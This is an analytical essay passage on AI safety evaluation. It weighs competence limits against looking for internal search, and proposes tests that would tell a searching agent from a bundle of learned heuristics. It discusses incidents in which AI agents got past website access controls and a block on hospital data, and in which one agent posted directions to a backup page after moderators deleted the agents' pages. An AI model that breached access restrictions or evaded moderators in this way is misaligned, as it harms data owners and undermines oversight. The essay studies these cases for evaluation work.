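A competence limit can account for groups if its resources include the number of agents, the models they use and whatever they share. The evaluator then tests the whole team as one system. This is practical for a company's own product, but less so for a model that anyone can combine with others. Ten models can form 1,023 teams even if no team uses the same model twice, and the evaluator would also have to choose roles and messages for each.

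### Do the limits capture the danger?

The main argument for competence limits is that harm depends on what a system does, not on how it computes its actions. Two agents that send the same requests to the Medicare portal get the same files, even if one compared several plans and the other followed a learned habit. A limit on getting past access controls would cover both agents, while a certificate that a system contains no search would exclude only the one that compared plans.

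A limit on the length or novelty of plans would have allowed both the wallet payment and the CrowdStrike update, because both were short, familiar actions. Such actions are also easy to repeat, and in Vaid's experiments other agents picked them up from a shared file.

I think these examples count only against badly chosen limits. A developer can define the class of goals as "getting past a website's access controls" and require a low success rate at that, whatever the length of the plan. But the incidents suggest that current models would exceed such a limit, so an argument that they are safe because they lack the ability would fail.

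Making the models less capable in order to meet the limit could make them much less useful. An agent that tries another source when a page won't load is doing its job. If the page won't load because the agent has no permission to see it, the same persistence can lead to a breach. The two cases may require nearly the same skills, but they differ in whether the agent respects the restriction.

Competence limits don't determine which goals a system pursues or which means it avoids. Claude Opus 5.5 was probably able to cheat in Vaid's tests and didn't, while much weaker models might cheat whenever they can. A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument therefore needs evidence about how it tends to behave, or controls on what it can access. Where a limit does hold, it protects people even if the model behaves worse than expected.

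### Why the mechanism may still matter

The best reason to keep looking for search is that finding it could help predict behaviour nobody has tested. A system that searches should cope with obstacles that fixed rules cannot handle, as the maze planner, unlike the table, could get round a closed passage.

Suppose defenders know three ways into a network, and testers confirm that an agent fails when all three are closed. If the agent has only a rule for each of those routes, its failure is strong evidence that the network is safe from it. An agent that searches may still find a fourth route, given more time or a better description of the network. The evaluator should therefore want a wider safety margin for the agent that searches, even if both get the same test scores.

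Some of OpenAI's agents did adapt. The hospital-data model got past a block, and when moderators deleted the agents' pages on the German wiki, one agent posted directions to a backup page, as Fortune reports. These adaptations suggest that the agents may have been searching, but do not prove it.

However, a large enough bundle of heuristics may adapt too. Suppose it contains 50 learned ways round an obstacle and a rule to try the next one whenever one fails. The agent can follow this rule without predicting what any of them will do. If a defence stops each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least one still works 99.5% of the time. Learned rules can also transfer to new problems. For example, a network without search solved some tasks in planning domains it had never seen.

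The two explanations do make different predictions:

| What evaluators change | A large bundle | A system that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles become less familiar but no harder to plan around | Success falls | Success holds up while its world model stays accurate |
| They announce a distant blockage before the agent starts | It tends to set off on its usual route | It changes its first move |
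| They allow more thinking time before any action | Performance changes little | Performance improves until it has considered the useful options |
| They edit the network's internal estimate of one plan's value | No consistent change | It switches to the plan that now scores best |

No row is decisive by itself. A bundle may contain rules for announced blockages and may need extra time to apply several rules in sequence. A planner with a poor world model will fail on unfamiliar obstacles. The internal edit is the most direct test, but researchers must first find those estimates, which they have done only partially even in small game-playing networks.

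Problems without learnable patterns would also help test for search. Cryptographic hash functions scramble text so thoroughly that the practical way to find an input with a particular kind of output is to try many. If an evaluator asks for an input whose hash begins with ten zero bits, a single guess works about once in 1,024 times, while checking 1,024 candidates succeeds 63% of the time. A system that often solves fresh puzzles like this is almost certainly trying candidates somewhere. It may do this in a program it has written, so the result would show that the whole system can search, but not that the network itself does. Failure would be weak evidence that the system can't search, because the network may be unable to calculate the hash at all.

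The order of events in the logs would help show whether the incidents involved search. If the hospital-data model sent a long series of failed requests before one worked, a bundle that keeps trying learned tricks would explain its success well. Search would be the better explanation if the model described the obstacle, considered several ways around it and chose one that worked the first time. The published excerpts from its reasoning show the model questioning whether its actions were ethical, but not how it found the way in.
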